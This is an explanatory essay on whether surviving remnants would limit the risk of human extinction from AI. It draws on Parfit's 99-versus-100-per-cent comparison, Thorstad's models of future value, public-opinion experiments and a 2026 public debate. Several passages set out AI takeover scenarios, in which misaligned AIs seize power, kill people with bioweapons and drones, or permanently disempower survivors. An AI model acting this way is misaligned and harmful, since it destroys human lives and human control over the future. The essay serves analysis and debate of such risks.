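# Whether a Small Surviving Population Would Limit the Risk of Human Extinction from AI

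## What the question is and what its terms mean

Some researchers think that a future artificial intelligence (AI), far more capable than people, could drive humanity extinct. A common reply is that people are so numerous and scattered that some would survive almost any disaster, so AI is unlikely to cause extinction even if it killed a great many people. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the American policy research institute RAND, stated this reply plainly in a 2025 *Scientific American* article, "Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?" His team began with the hypothesis that humans are "too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed across the planet" for AI to wipe out. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks that a few thousand could eventually revive the species.

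The study behind the claim did not fully support the hypothesis. Vermeer's team asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and concluded that killing everyone would be very hard but possible. The study therefore does not rule out a catastrophe with no survivors.

History gives the claim some support. According to the scholarly review *Extinction of the human species*, human extinction would require events that have been very improbable in the past or are unprecedented. But the review treats this as a reason for deep uncertainty, not reassurance. Humanity's long survival of volcanoes, plagues and other people is weak evidence about whether it would survive a new kind of opponent.

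### Two readings of the claim

"Limiting the risk" can mean that survivors make extinction less probable, because someone on an island or in a submarine lives through a catastrophe that would otherwise have ended the species. It can also mean that survivors make the catastrophe less bad, because although almost everyone dies, the people who are left have children and perhaps rebuild. People arguing about AI easily switch between these meanings because both involve the same survivors.

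The online essay *Extinction Attacks* describes two scenarios that show how the meanings differ. In one, by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, a biological weapon kills almost everyone and drones then kill the rest. In the other, by Josh Clymer, an AI's biological weapon kills all but 3 per cent of humanity, and the survivors, about 250 million people at today's population, have no power.

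Whether survivors would prevent extinction is a separate question from how much their survival would improve the outcome. In Clymer's scenario, the survivors prevent extinction, but it is doubtful that they make the catastrophe much less bad if neither they nor their descendants ever again decide anything important. In Kokotajlo's scenario, some people outlast the disease, but drones then find them, so outlasting it does nothing to prevent extinction. If the drones had left them alone, they might have rebuilt, and their survival would have mattered a great deal.

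### The terms

Extinction, in the strict sense, means that no living human is left. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) use the word this way in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* and accept that a catastrophe could kill billions of people without causing extinction. They also distinguish extinction from the loss of the ability to reproduce. If only a few elderly people survived on separate continents, humanity would not yet be extinct, but it soon would be unless some technology helped them.

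A remnant is the small part of humanity still alive after a catastrophe that killed almost everyone, and near-extinction is a catastrophe that leaves a remnant. The newsletter writer Archer (2026), in *So AI Is Going to Kill Us All. How, Exactly?*, cites an estimate that a full nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, largely through famine. That would not count as near-extinction, because it would leave around three billion people, far too many to call a remnant.

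An existential catastrophe is the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Extinction is one way to lose it. Sienicki and Sienicki name two others that leave people alive. Civilization could collapse so thoroughly that the survivors never regain the capacity to rebuild it, or humanity could be permanently disempowered, meaning that people lose control over their future and cannot regain it. Disempowerment need not involve any deaths. People might hand one decision after another to automated systems, each time for a sensible reason, until they can no longer change course, even if they are numerous and prosperous.

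A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers did not intend. Those aims need not be hostile. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned of extinction from AI, told CNN that indifferent AIs seeking more computers, with no reason to keep the planet habitable, would by default make it impossible for people to survive there. In an AI takeover, misaligned AIs seize effectively all power from humans.

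Takeover and mass death are separate events, though many accounts treat them as one. The essay *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* accepts that AIs with all the power and no concern for people would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. But it adds that an AI misaligned enough to take over might still care slightly about keeping humans alive, or might benefit from doing so. Another essay, *Levels of Doom*, argues that confusing extinction with disempowerment makes it harder to disagree usefully, since each side may be attacking a claim the other never made.

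The definitions also make it possible to state exactly what survivors would have to do in order to limit the risk. Sienicki and Sienicki count an outcome as existential if it involves extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment. Suppose that a catastrophe, C, has happened. The chance that it turns out to be existential is then a sum:

P(existential | C) = P(extinction | C) + P(people survive, but collapse or disempowerment is permanent | C)

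To use invented numbers, C might carry a 60 per cent chance of extinction if everybody lived in a few large cities, and the scattering of people across the globe might cut that to 10 per cent. Some people would then survive in the other 50 per cent of cases. If those survivors recovered, the chance of an existential catastrophe would fall by 50 points too, but if they lived permanently under an AI's control, it would not fall at all. Vermeer's arithmetic bears on the chance of extinction, but not on the chance that survivors never recover. It also doesn't cover cases in which humanity loses control gradually and no catastrophe happens, where being scattered is no protection.

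The time period also matters, because "no extinction within ten years" is a weaker claim than "no extinction". The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* argues against Vermeer that an AI that had permanently taken control would not need to act quickly, and that people who survived the first decade could still die in a later one.

### How large a remnant is

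About 8.3 billion people are alive, according to Scripps News. Percentages close to 100 look similar, but they represent very different numbers of people.

| Share of people killed | Survivors | One survivor for every |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 830 million | 10 people alive before |
| 97% (Clymer's scenario) | 249 million | 33 |
| 99% | 83 million | 100 |
| 99.9% | 8.3 million | 1,000 |
| 99.99% (Vermeer's disease) | 830,000 | 10,000 |
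| 99.999% | 83,000 | 100,000 |
| 99.99994% | 5,000 | 1.7 million |
| 100% | 0 | none |

The size of the surviving population matters to every later step, because "some people would survive" covers both 83 million survivors and 5,000, and an argument that holds for the first group may fail completely for the second. Eighty-three million is roughly the population of Germany. A group that large, drawn more or less at random, would include surgeons, farmers, electrical engineers and people who know how to run a refinery. Five thousand is a cut-off below which some forecasters already speak of extinction. If 5,000 survivors were evenly spread, there would be about 25 in each country, and many of them would never meet another survivor.

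The arithmetic can also mislead by suggesting that some people would always survive. Three disasters in a row, each killing 99 per cent of the people whom the last one spared, would still leave 8,300 alive. That calculation assumes that everyone has the same chance of surviving, whereas real disasters spare or destroy whole communities together. Vermeer thinks that the main obstacle for an AI using disease would be the communities that cut themselves off, and whether those communities live depends on whether anything goes looking for them. A fixed percentage describes an epidemic tolerably well, but it is a poor description of a search for survivors.

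### The dispute of September 2026

Philosophers and a small circle of AI researchers had been interested in the difference between "almost everyone" and "everyone" for years. It became a public matter on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In posts on X explaining the decision, reprinted in the Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, Coxon accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and said that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" by the end of 2030.

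Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend), replied publicly that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that the risk from present models was low, and that he worried about a superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. The International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reported that Coxon made the same distinction on CNN, saying, "Right now there's no risk of extinction."

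Coxon's resignation post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Fortune (2026) described the resignation as at least the fifth notable resignation or mass statement over safety since 2023, distinguished partly by the backing of Hubinger, a senior member of the company's own staff.

Soares means "kill all humans" literally, though many readers took it for a figure of speech. He told CNN, "It really is about literally everyone on the planet dying", and called this the most likely outcome. MIRI had already expressed the same view in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which Soares co-wrote. *The Problem* states that if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like present methods, the expected outcome is human extinction.

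Others in the debate chose different words. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that week, expects that humanity would permanently lose control of a superintelligence built without more robust alignment, and wrote that "most people could die" if that happened. In the table above, "most" could mean anything from half of humanity to all but a few thousand people. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has spoken of a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly", which does not specify a number of deaths. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* explained that some people who give odds of "doom" mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control. Newspapers printed these figures side by side in September as if they were estimates of the same event, though they may well refer to different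 ones.

The sceptics disputed the word "all". In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) granted, for the sake of argument, that machines could be superintelligent and intent on taking over. He objected that somebody would still have to explain how this led to the complete annihilation of the species, and wrote that he had never seen anyone do so with sophistication. The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) quoted Vermeer, who called extinction forecasts "prophecies" that rest on untestable assumptions. Coxon conceded part of this in a post reported by CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), writing that it was "very difficult to convey specific scenarios".

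Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *How Could AI Kill All Humans?*, thinks that the demand for specifics is something of a trap. If a man doubts that the CIA could kill him and is told it could use a gun, he will say that he would wear a bulletproof vest, and the discussion turns to vests instead of the CIA's general advantage. That seems right about one man but less obviously right about 8.3 billion people in every climate on Earth, since an advantage large enough to defeat humanity need not be large enough to find everyone. Marcus's request for a further argument to get from "most" to "all" is therefore reasonable. He would have a weaker case if he took the lack of one as a reason for calm, because a catastrophe that killed most people but not all could still be existential.

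Whether survivors would limit the risk depends on several questions. The first is how much worse it would be for everyone to die than for 99 per cent to die, a comparison that the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous. The answer depends on one's ethics, particularly on whether it is a loss if future people are never born. If much of the loss lies in the future, the second question is whether a surviving population of a given size could last and rebuild. The third is whether the AI that caused the catastrophe would still be running and, if so, whether it could reach the survivors and would have a reason to kill them. If it let them live, the fourth is how good life under its control would be for them and later generations. The answers affect how one should interpret published forecasts, which do not all count survivors the same way, and whether governments should prepare differently for 99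 per cent deaths than for 100.

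## Parfit's comparison of 99 and 100 per cent deaths

The usual way to compare near-extinction with extinction is a thought experiment from population ethics, the branch of philosophy about choices that affect who will ever live. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He took each to be worse than the one before and asked which of the two gaps is larger. He guessed that most people would choose the gap between peace and the 99 per cent war, but he thought the gap between 99 and 100 per cent was "very much greater".

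At today's population, the 99 per cent war would kill about 8.2 billion people, and killing the survivors as well would add only 83 million deaths. Parfit nevertheless considered the second loss greater because of the future it would prevent. The Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization began only a few thousand years ago. If the whole of that possible history lasted a day, everything so far would fit into a fraction of a second. Killing everyone would end this history, which survivors might otherwise resume.

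Parfit expected two groups with little else in common to agree with him. Classical utilitarians judge an outcome by the total happiness in it, and extinction would prevent the happiness of every later generation. Other people see little value in a sum of happiness and care about what the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called "ideal goods": science, art and progress towards a just world. For them, extinction would be so bad because it would prevent the highest achievements of these kinds, which would come in future centuries. Parfit's main example was his own subject, ethics. He wrote that large numbers of people had studied it without religion only since about 1960, so it was the least advanced of the arts and sciences and might have the furthest to go.

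Coghlan, in *What's The Worst That Could Happen?*, thinks the argument is stronger if it covers the whole range of human achievement, including law, medicine and architecture. He also gives a reason that does not depend on progress. People can wrong one another, and care for one another, more deeply than other creatures can, so a world with people in it is richer even if they never discover anything new. If human relationships are what matters, a few thousand surviving farmers would already have saved a good deal of what Parfit feared losing, but if further achievement is what matters, survivors would have to rebuild universities and laboratories first.

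### What the ranking assumes about recovery

Survivors preserve humanity's long future only if they or their descendants recover from the catastrophe. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, point out that arguments like Parfit's assume a good chance of such a recovery. Some algebra shows how good that chance has to be. Parfit gave no formula, so this one only illustrates his reasoning, with invented numbers.

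Let D be the loss from the deaths of everyone alive, F the lost future (the value of all the lives and achievements that would have followed) and q the recovery chance, meaning the probability that a remnant survives, rebuilds and regains a future as good as the one lost. Suppose that losses simply add up. Then:

Loss from 99 per cent deaths = 0.99D + (1 − q)F

Loss from 100 per cent deaths = D + F

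Subtracting the first line from the second gives 0.01D + qF, the extra loss when the last 1 per cent also die. If they survive, the catastrophe is less bad by the same amount. Unless the future is worth very little, nearly all of this amount comes from qF, because the survivors' own lives account for only 0.01D.

Parfit's ranking holds if killing the last 1 per cent adds more loss than killing the first 99 per cent:

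0.01D + qF > 0.99D + (1 − q)F

which simplifies to

(2q − 1)F > 0.98D

The right-hand side is always positive, but the left-hand side is positive only if q is above one half. Parfit's ranking therefore fails, however large F is, if survivors have an even chance of recovery or less. His argument relies on the size of the future, but if survivors will probably never recover, the 99 per cent war has already destroyed most of the future that people could expect. A larger F then adds more to that loss than to the loss from killing the last survivors.

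If D is 1 and F is 1,000, the future is worth a thousand times as much as the lives of everyone now alive.

| Recovery chance (q) | Loss from 99% deaths | Extra loss if the last 1% die | Near-extinction as a share of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 1,000.01 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 100.99 | 900.01 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 500.99 | 500.01 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 900.99 | 100.01 | 90% |
| 0 | 1,000.99 | 0.01 | more than 99.9% |

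Near-extinction is about a tenth as bad as extinction if the chance of recovery is 90 per cent, but about nine tenths as bad if the chance is 10 per cent, in which case the survivors make little difference. Parfit also went beyond ranking the two gaps and claimed that the second was *very much* greater. When F is huge, the second gap is about q/(1 − q) times the first. This ratio is nine at q = 0.9 but only one and a half at q = 0.6, so his claim holds only if the survivors are very likely to recover.

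If F is zero, the loss from near-extinction is 0.99D and the loss from extinction is D. The ratio is 0.99 whatever the chance of recovery, and the last 1 per cent of deaths matter as much as any other 1 per cent. Some ethical views come close to this because they give no weight to the lives of people who would otherwise never exist.

The formula simplifies by treating recovery as all or nothing, although q can also stand for the average share of the lost future that survivors regain. It also ignores how long recovery takes. Survivors who took a thousand years to rebuild would lose those years even if they succeeded, which would matter little if the future would otherwise have lasted a billion years, but a lot if it would have been short.

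Recovery also requires more than survival. In *On Theory X and What Matters Most*, Beard and Kaczmarek change Parfit's example so that the survivors of the 99 per cent war huddle in tribes through a winter of several hundred years and then inherit a ruined planet. Humanity goes on for millions of years, but nobody ever again has a life much better than bearable. Beard and Kaczmarek judge this case by a theory pieced together from Parfit's late papers, on which no number of such lives can make up for losing the best things in life, such as great art, science and deep love. They conclude that the step from peace to the 99 per cent war now accounts for most of the loss, which reverses Parfit's ranking. In the formula, q is zero in this case, even though the remnant survives for longer than our species has existed.

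A smaller population could also last indefinitely without ever growing back. Alexandrie gives the example of a catastrophe that kills 10 per cent of people. If the population later catches up, much less than 10 per cent of future lives are lost, but if it never does, the loss could be 10 per cent or more. By the same reasoning, if a catastrophe killed 99 per cent of people and the population stayed 99 per cent lower, 99 per cent of future lives would be lost. For anyone who simply counts lives, that would be 99 per cent as bad as extinction. Alexandrie and Eden found that standard economic models of fertility do not guarantee that the population would recover.

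In Parfit's 99 per cent case, a nuclear war kills most people and then ends. The survivors face hunger and cold, but no enemy is still hunting or ruling them. If a misaligned AI had killed the 99 per cent and was still running, q would depend on its behaviour as well as on the survivors' skills and numbers. Even someone who shares Parfit's ethics therefore cannot simply apply his ranking to AI.

### How large the lost future is

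A billion years is ten million centuries, which makes an F of 1,000 look modest. In *High risk, low reward*, which opens with Parfit's example, the philosopher David Thorstad objects that a billion years is how long people *could* last on Earth, not how long they should expect to last. He accepts for the sake of argument that future lives count as much as present ones, but questions the size of F by asking how likely those lives are to happen.

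His simplest model gives every century of human existence the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. If r is 20 per cent, humanity has an 80 per cent chance of getting through the first century, a 64 per cent chance of getting through the first two, 51 per cent for three, and so on. Adding up the value of each century multiplied by the chance of reaching its end gives:

Expected value of the future = v(1 − r)/r

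This comes to four centuries' worth of value if r is 20 per cent, and 999 if r is 0.1 per cent. Thorstad's 20 per cent is about the size of the figures often given by the people who argue hardest for preventing extinction. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studied under Parfit, puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and participants at a 2008 Oxford conference gave a median of 19 per cent for extinction by then. The higher they think the risk is, the less future value they can expect to save by preventing any one disaster, because another will probably follow.

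*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) makes the same point about the billion years. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk of extinction per century would have to be below about two in a million, roughly a hundred thousand times lower than the estimates just given.

This weakens Parfit's ranking less than it first appears to. Suppose that the deaths of everyone alive are as bad as losing one century of human life, which is probably too high, since most people now living have well under a century left. Then D is 1 and F is 4, and the ranking holds if q is above about 0.62 instead of just over 0.5. With a 90 per cent chance of recovery, near-extinction is 28 per cent as bad as extinction, and killing the last 1 per cent still adds 2.6 times as much loss as killing the first 99. But the second gap is no longer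 "very much" greater than the first, since it would be only about four times as large even if recovery were certain.

A delay in rebuilding matters more if humanity's future is short. If survivors needed three centuries to rebuild and faced the same 20 per cent risk in each, they would have only about a 50 per cent chance of surviving long enough to do so.

The figure of four centuries also assumes that every century has the same value. Thorstad considers futures in which value grows, with a 20 per cent risk in each century. If value grows in proportion to the number of centuries, so that the tenth century from now is worth ten times the present one, his formula makes the future worth 20 present centuries. If value grows with the square of the number of centuries, the figure is 180. If it grows with the cube, as it might if people settled space in every direction at a steady speed, the figure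 is 2,420. Thorstad warns against relying on such growth, because the best population forecasts point to a shrinking humanity and because settlement on that scale would have to begin soon to make much difference. The size of F therefore depends heavily on whether people ever leave the Earth in large numbers, and nobody has good evidence about that.

Ord and others reply instead that the risk will not stay at 20 per cent. Humanity has recently acquired the means to destroy itself and has not yet learned to control them. If it survives this period, which the astronomer Carl Sagan called the "time of perils", later centuries may be much safer. Parfit came to a similar view. In a passage from his last book that Beard and Kaczmarek quote, he wrote that if humanity survives the next few centuries, its descendants could end these risks by spreading through the galaxy.

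Thorstad gives a formula for this case too. It produces the following values for the future, in centuries like the present one, if the risk is 20 per cent a century while the danger lasts:

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% a century | Later risk of 0.1% a century |
|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 65 | 641 |
| 5 centuries | 35 | 330 |
| 10 centuries | 14 | 111 |
| 20 centuries | 5 | 15 |
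| 50 centuries | 4 | 4 |

The reply succeeds only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20 per cent chance of dying every day. If the danger lasts for a weekend, it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving it, because a long life probably follows. If it lasts for a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

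Thorstad then examines three reasons for expecting the risk to fall. One is that humanity will grow wiser. He finds this too vague to support a fall of the size required, and where he can make it precise, it seems too weak. If every country cared about the whole world's safety instead of only its own, India and China would each consider the safety of less than seven times as many people as before, because each already contains more than 15 per cent of the world's people. Thorstad thinks the risk would have to fall by a much larger factor than that.

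Another reason comes from economics. In some countries pollution rose as people became richer, then fell once they were rich enough to care about it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a writer on AI who trained as an economist, built a growth model in which the risk of extinction follows the same curve. As people grow richer, further consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they move workers and research into safety. Thorstad considers this among the best arguments, but he doubts that it fits the risks people worry about most. In the model, danger comes from consumption, whereas the danger from engineered diseases and AI comes from new technology. Safety research can also create dangers, since a machine that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. The model also assumes that societies spend the ideal amount on safety, which they plainly don't at present.

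The third is settling other planets, which Parfit hoped people would do. Thorstad grants that this would protect people against asteroids and volcanoes. But Ord puts the total risk from natural causes at only one in 10,000 a century, and a few colonists on Mars would be a poor defence against a superintelligent machine that had already taken over the Earth.

Thorstad leaves out the argument that AI might itself end the dangerous period, for instance by putting civilization under a single authority able to manage every other risk. He says the question is too large for his paper. This is a large gap when assessing AI risk, because a machine powerful enough to kill almost everyone might also be powerful enough to make the rest of history safe. The value of that safety would depend heavily on who controlled the future.

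Thorstad's criticisms show that nobody has made a convincing case that the risk will fall soon and far, but they do not rule out such a fall, and F is an average over both possibilities. Someone who gave a 90 per cent chance to a permanent risk of 20 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance to a fall to 0.1 per cent after two centuries, would still value the future at about 68 centuries. At that value, Parfit's ranking again requires a recovery chance only slightly above one half. The 10 per cent is a guess, and Thorstad could fairly ask what supports it. But to keep F down to about four centuries, he would need to be nearly certain that the danger will never pass, which he does not claim in his paper.

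A very large F can seem to demand too much of people. A review of Ord's book *The Precipice* in The New York Review of Books does similar arithmetic and finds that removing all human-made risk would raise the value of the future from about six centuries to 10,000 centuries. The reviewer argues that such a large gain would seem to oblige people to sacrifice almost anything for it, and philosophers often take unlimited demands as a sign that a moral theory has gone wrong. This is a reasonable worry about what people owe to the future, but it is a weaker objection to Parfit's ranking, because a person can believe that extinction would be far worse than near-extinction and still deny that anyone must give up everything to prevent it.

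### How people judge the comparison

Parfit also predicted that most people would disagree with him. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested this prediction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. Other writers had often cited the prediction, but nobody had tested it before, according to a post by one of the three, also titled *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Future of Life Institute, 2019).

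The researchers replaced Parfit's "peace" with "no catastrophe" and his nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe. They also changed the 99 per cent death toll to 80 per cent to make recovery more believable. Participants ranked the three outcomes from best to worst. Those who put no catastrophe first and 100 per cent deaths last then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80 per cent deaths or between 80 and 100 per cent deaths. The researchers counted people who chose the second answer as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

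In the British sample of 1,251 people, a control group saw only the three bare outcomes. Of the 213 people in this group who gave the expected ranking, 50 found extinction uniquely bad, or 23 per cent. Four other groups saw altered versions:

- In the animal version, the catastrophe killed zebras instead of people.
- In the sterilization version, nobody died, but 80 or 100 per cent of people could no longer have children.
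- The long-term version asked participants to remember that humanity could recover and have a long future unless everyone died.
- The good-future version promised that, unless everyone died, humanity would recover fully and live for a very long time without war, crime or depression.

Schubert and colleagues repeated the whole experiment with 855 Americans and ran two of the versions with 196 Oxford students. They also recruited 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause, most of them through an effective altruism newsletter and online groups.

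| Share finding extinction uniquely bad | Control | Animals | Sterilization | Long term | Good future |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British public | 23% | 44% | 47% | 50% | 77% |
| American public | 19% | 35% | 29% | 39% | 67% |
| Oxford students | 37% | not tested | not tested | not tested | 77% |
| People focused on existential risk | 86% | not tested | not tested | not tested | 95% |

Parfit was right that most people would disagree with him, at least for 80 per cent deaths. With 99 per cent deaths, the majority might well be larger. In the same algebra, Parfit's ranking requires (2q − 1)F to exceed only 0.6D when the smaller catastrophe kills 80 per cent of people, compared with 0.98D when it kills 99 per cent. The 80 per cent catastrophe would also leave 1.7 billion people alive, who would be more likely to recover than 83 million. Using 80 per cent therefore made it easier to agree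 with Parfit, but three quarters of the British control group did not.

Participants' answers do not necessarily show that they reject Parfit's ethics. The control version does not specify whether survivors recover or what the future is like, so participants had to make their own assumptions about q and F. Someone who accepts every step of Parfit's reasoning, but expects survivors to be permanently miserable, should say that the first 80 per cent of deaths are the greater loss. In a separate American survey, Schubert and colleagues found that people expected the future to be only about as good as the present, and that those who expected a better future thought extinction worse.

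The good-future version removes this ambiguity by stating that recovery is certain and that the future is long and happy, which amounts to setting q at 1 and making F enormous. Most people given this version sided with Parfit, but a third of the Americans and nearly a quarter of the British still didn't. Their disagreement seems to be about values. Some may think that nobody loses anything by never being born, though others may not have believed the premise.

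Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and overlook the long term. The evidence that they overlook the long term is fairly good, since a short reminder roughly doubled the share agreeing with Parfit in both countries, although some participants may have taken it as a hint about the answer the researchers wanted. The evidence that they focus on victims is weaker. Sterilization kills nobody, so if sympathy for the dead were the main obstacle, most people should have found total sterilization uniquely bad. Fewer than half did in Britain, and 29 per cent did in the United States, where the difference from the control group was not statistically significant. Participants may have felt strongly for living people who could not have children, or may not have thought it a great loss if later generations never existed.

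A large majority of the group focused on existential risk reached Parfit's conclusion without a reminder, which shows how far specialists and the public can differ. But they had already chosen the cause, and many had presumably met his argument before, so their answers are not independent support for it. The researchers suggest that this judgement may draw people to the work, though they could equally have formed it through the work.

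The number of people who agree with Parfit cannot settle whether he is right, but the experiments can show how stable the common answer is. Many people abandon it after two or three sentences about the future, so they had probably not thought it through. In both countries, participants who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were also more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. This is some reason not to treat the 23 per cent as the public's considered view, but it does not justify treating the 77 per cent that way either, because those participants were judging a world that nobody can promise.

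Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, surveyed 2,147 people in the United States and China. About two thirds in each country said extinction within the next hundred years would be bad, between 7 and 9 per cent said it would be good, and the rest said neither. The reasons American participants endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of the people dying. Parfit's considerations are therefore familiar to ordinary people, even if few apply them when comparing two catastrophes.

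The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15 per cent. Participants were also asked how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority. The median answer was 30 per cent among the Americans and 40 per cent among the Chinese participants. When another American group ranked eight public issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes. Their answers varied more for extinction than for any other issue.

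Coleman and colleagues then tried to change these priorities. In one experiment, some participants first considered a risk to a city of one million people, which made the greater scale of extinction clear. The median risk they required before putting extinction first fell from 20 per cent to 9.5 per cent, but when they had to divide limited resources between preventing extinction and other issues, they chose much as before. In another experiment, participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of an event by the size of its consequences, but this did not change their priorities either.

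These results cannot be used to update the 23 per cent figure, because Coleman and colleagues did not ask participants to compare extinction with a catastrophe that left survivors. They also collected the answers between July 2022 and March 2024, long before the public argument of September 2026, and opinion may have shifted since. But the results suggest a limit to what Parfit's argument can achieve in politics. Reminding people about the future changes which catastrophe they call worse, but reminding them about the scale of extinction does not seem to change their spending priorities.

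People may also value how long humanity lasts, apart from how many people ever live. In *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues asked participants to choose between a humanity of one billion people at a time lasting 300 years and a humanity of one million at a time lasting 300,000 years. The total number of people and their happiness were the same, and participants preferred the smaller humanity that lasted longer. For anyone who shares this preference, a remnant that survived for hundreds of thousands of years without growing back would preserve much of the value that extinction would destroy, although a utilitarian who counts only happy lives would say it preserved almost none.

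## Ethical views that weigh a remnant differently

Parfit's ranking depends on counting the lost future as a loss. Many philosophers do not count it, or think it matters for reasons other than the happiness of future people. Nearly all of them agree that the deaths of 8.2 billion people would be terrible, but they disagree about how much it would matter that the other 83 million survived.

The philosopher Émile Torres classifies views on human extinction by distinguishing the process of going extinct, in which people suffer and die, from the state of being extinct, in which nobody exists. Under what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is exactly as bad as the process that leads to it. Under further-loss views, the state of being extinct is also a loss, so extinction can be a tragedy even if nobody suffers on the way. Pro-extinctionists think that state would be better than humanity's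 continued existence, though nearly all of them condemn killing people to bring it about.

Torres imagines a catastrophe that kills people over the course of a week. Almost everyone thinks it gets worse with each death. Once the last person dies, an equivalence theorist thinks the harm stops rising, a further-loss theorist thinks it rises sharply, and a pro-extinctionist thinks things have begun to improve. If a remnant survives, the catastrophe stops just before the last death, so people's view of that death largely determines how much they think the remnant's survival matters.

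In 2025 Torres, who is sceptical that AI will kill everyone, applied this scheme to ways a superintelligence could end humanity. If it persuaded people by good arguments to stop having children, and the last of them died about 120 years later, nothing bad would have happened on an equivalence view, but on a further-loss view it could be among the worst events in history. If it killed everyone with drones and diseases, holders of both views would be horrified, for partly different reasons. If it killed everyone instantly and without warning, an equivalence theorist would first have to decide whether a painless death harms the person who dies, which Epicurus denied.

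Torres leans towards an equivalence view but does not regard extinction as an ordinary disaster scaled up. People in trouble comfort one another by saying that it isn't the end of the world, and people facing extinction could not. Killing the last 1 per cent might therefore add more than 1 per cent to the harm, even if the lost future is given no weight. The effect could be small, though, because a sudden attack would leave people little time to despair, and because the survivors of near-extinction would grieve for decades, a harm that would not occur if everyone died.

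Further-loss views also require a comparison with what would otherwise have happened. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, describes an argument that extinction is never much of a loss, because if the last people had not died when they did, the same cause would probably have killed them soon afterwards. The same puzzle arises when a bus kills a young woman. If the nearest alternative is that the crash maims her and she dies a few weeks later, her death seems to have deprived her of only those weeks. That is surely the wrong comparison for her, but it may be the right one for a remnant. Whoever kills 5,000 people in a ruined world deprives humanity of what those people would have achieved, but the earlier catastrophe is to blame for the rest of the loss.

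### Person-affecting views

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone who exists or will exist anyway. People who are never born lose nothing, so F is zero and near-extinction is about 99 per cent as bad as extinction, whatever the chance of recovery. The figure is approximate because the survivors' hunger and bereavement also count. If the rest of their lives were worse than death, near-extinction would be worse than extinction on this view.

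Ordinary practice seems to support it. When governments decide whether to make a road safer, they count the lives it will save but not the descendants those people will go on to have, even though the descendants will together enjoy far more well-being. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, discuss this example from the philosopher John Broome and offer another explanation, that officials know almost nothing about what the descendants' lives will be like. When a policy is meant to improve future lives, as with genetic screening, analysts do count its effect on them.

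The hard case for the person-affecting view is a virus that painlessly makes everybody sterile. Nobody would die early, so the only losses would be the distress of people who wanted children and the hardship of growing old with no young people to do the work. A person-affecting theorist would probably think this much less bad than the 99 per cent war, even though the virus would end the species and the war might not. Sidgwick thought it would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes" for everyone to refuse to have children.

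A more serious difficulty is the non-identity problem. Each person comes from one particular egg and one particular sperm, so a child conceived a month later would have been somebody else. Finneron-Burns (2015) explains in *What We Owe to Future People* that many choices, even going for a walk, can affect when people conceive, and therefore who is born. If a choice leads to people whose lives are poor but still worth living, it has not harmed them, because otherwise they would never have existed.

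Near-extinction would change who is born about as much as anything could. One catastrophe might leave its survivors with good soil and libraries, and their descendants might live well for ten thousand years. Another might kill and injure exactly the same people but poison the soil, so that the survivors' descendants have lives barely worth living for the same ten thousand years. On the simple person-affecting view, the poisoning makes the second catastrophe no worse for any of those descendants, since different people would have been born without it. This is very hard to believe, so few philosophers who take the problem seriously are satisfied with the view in this form.

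Parfit, who made the problem famous, described a way around it in a paper published after his death. He proposed that an outcome can be worse because it benefits people less, and that a good life benefits the person who lives it, even though never existing would not have been worse for them. On this view, the poisoned soil makes the outcome worse because the people who are born have less good lives than the different people who would otherwise have been born. But the lost future also counts again, because extinction denies good lives to everyone who would have had them.

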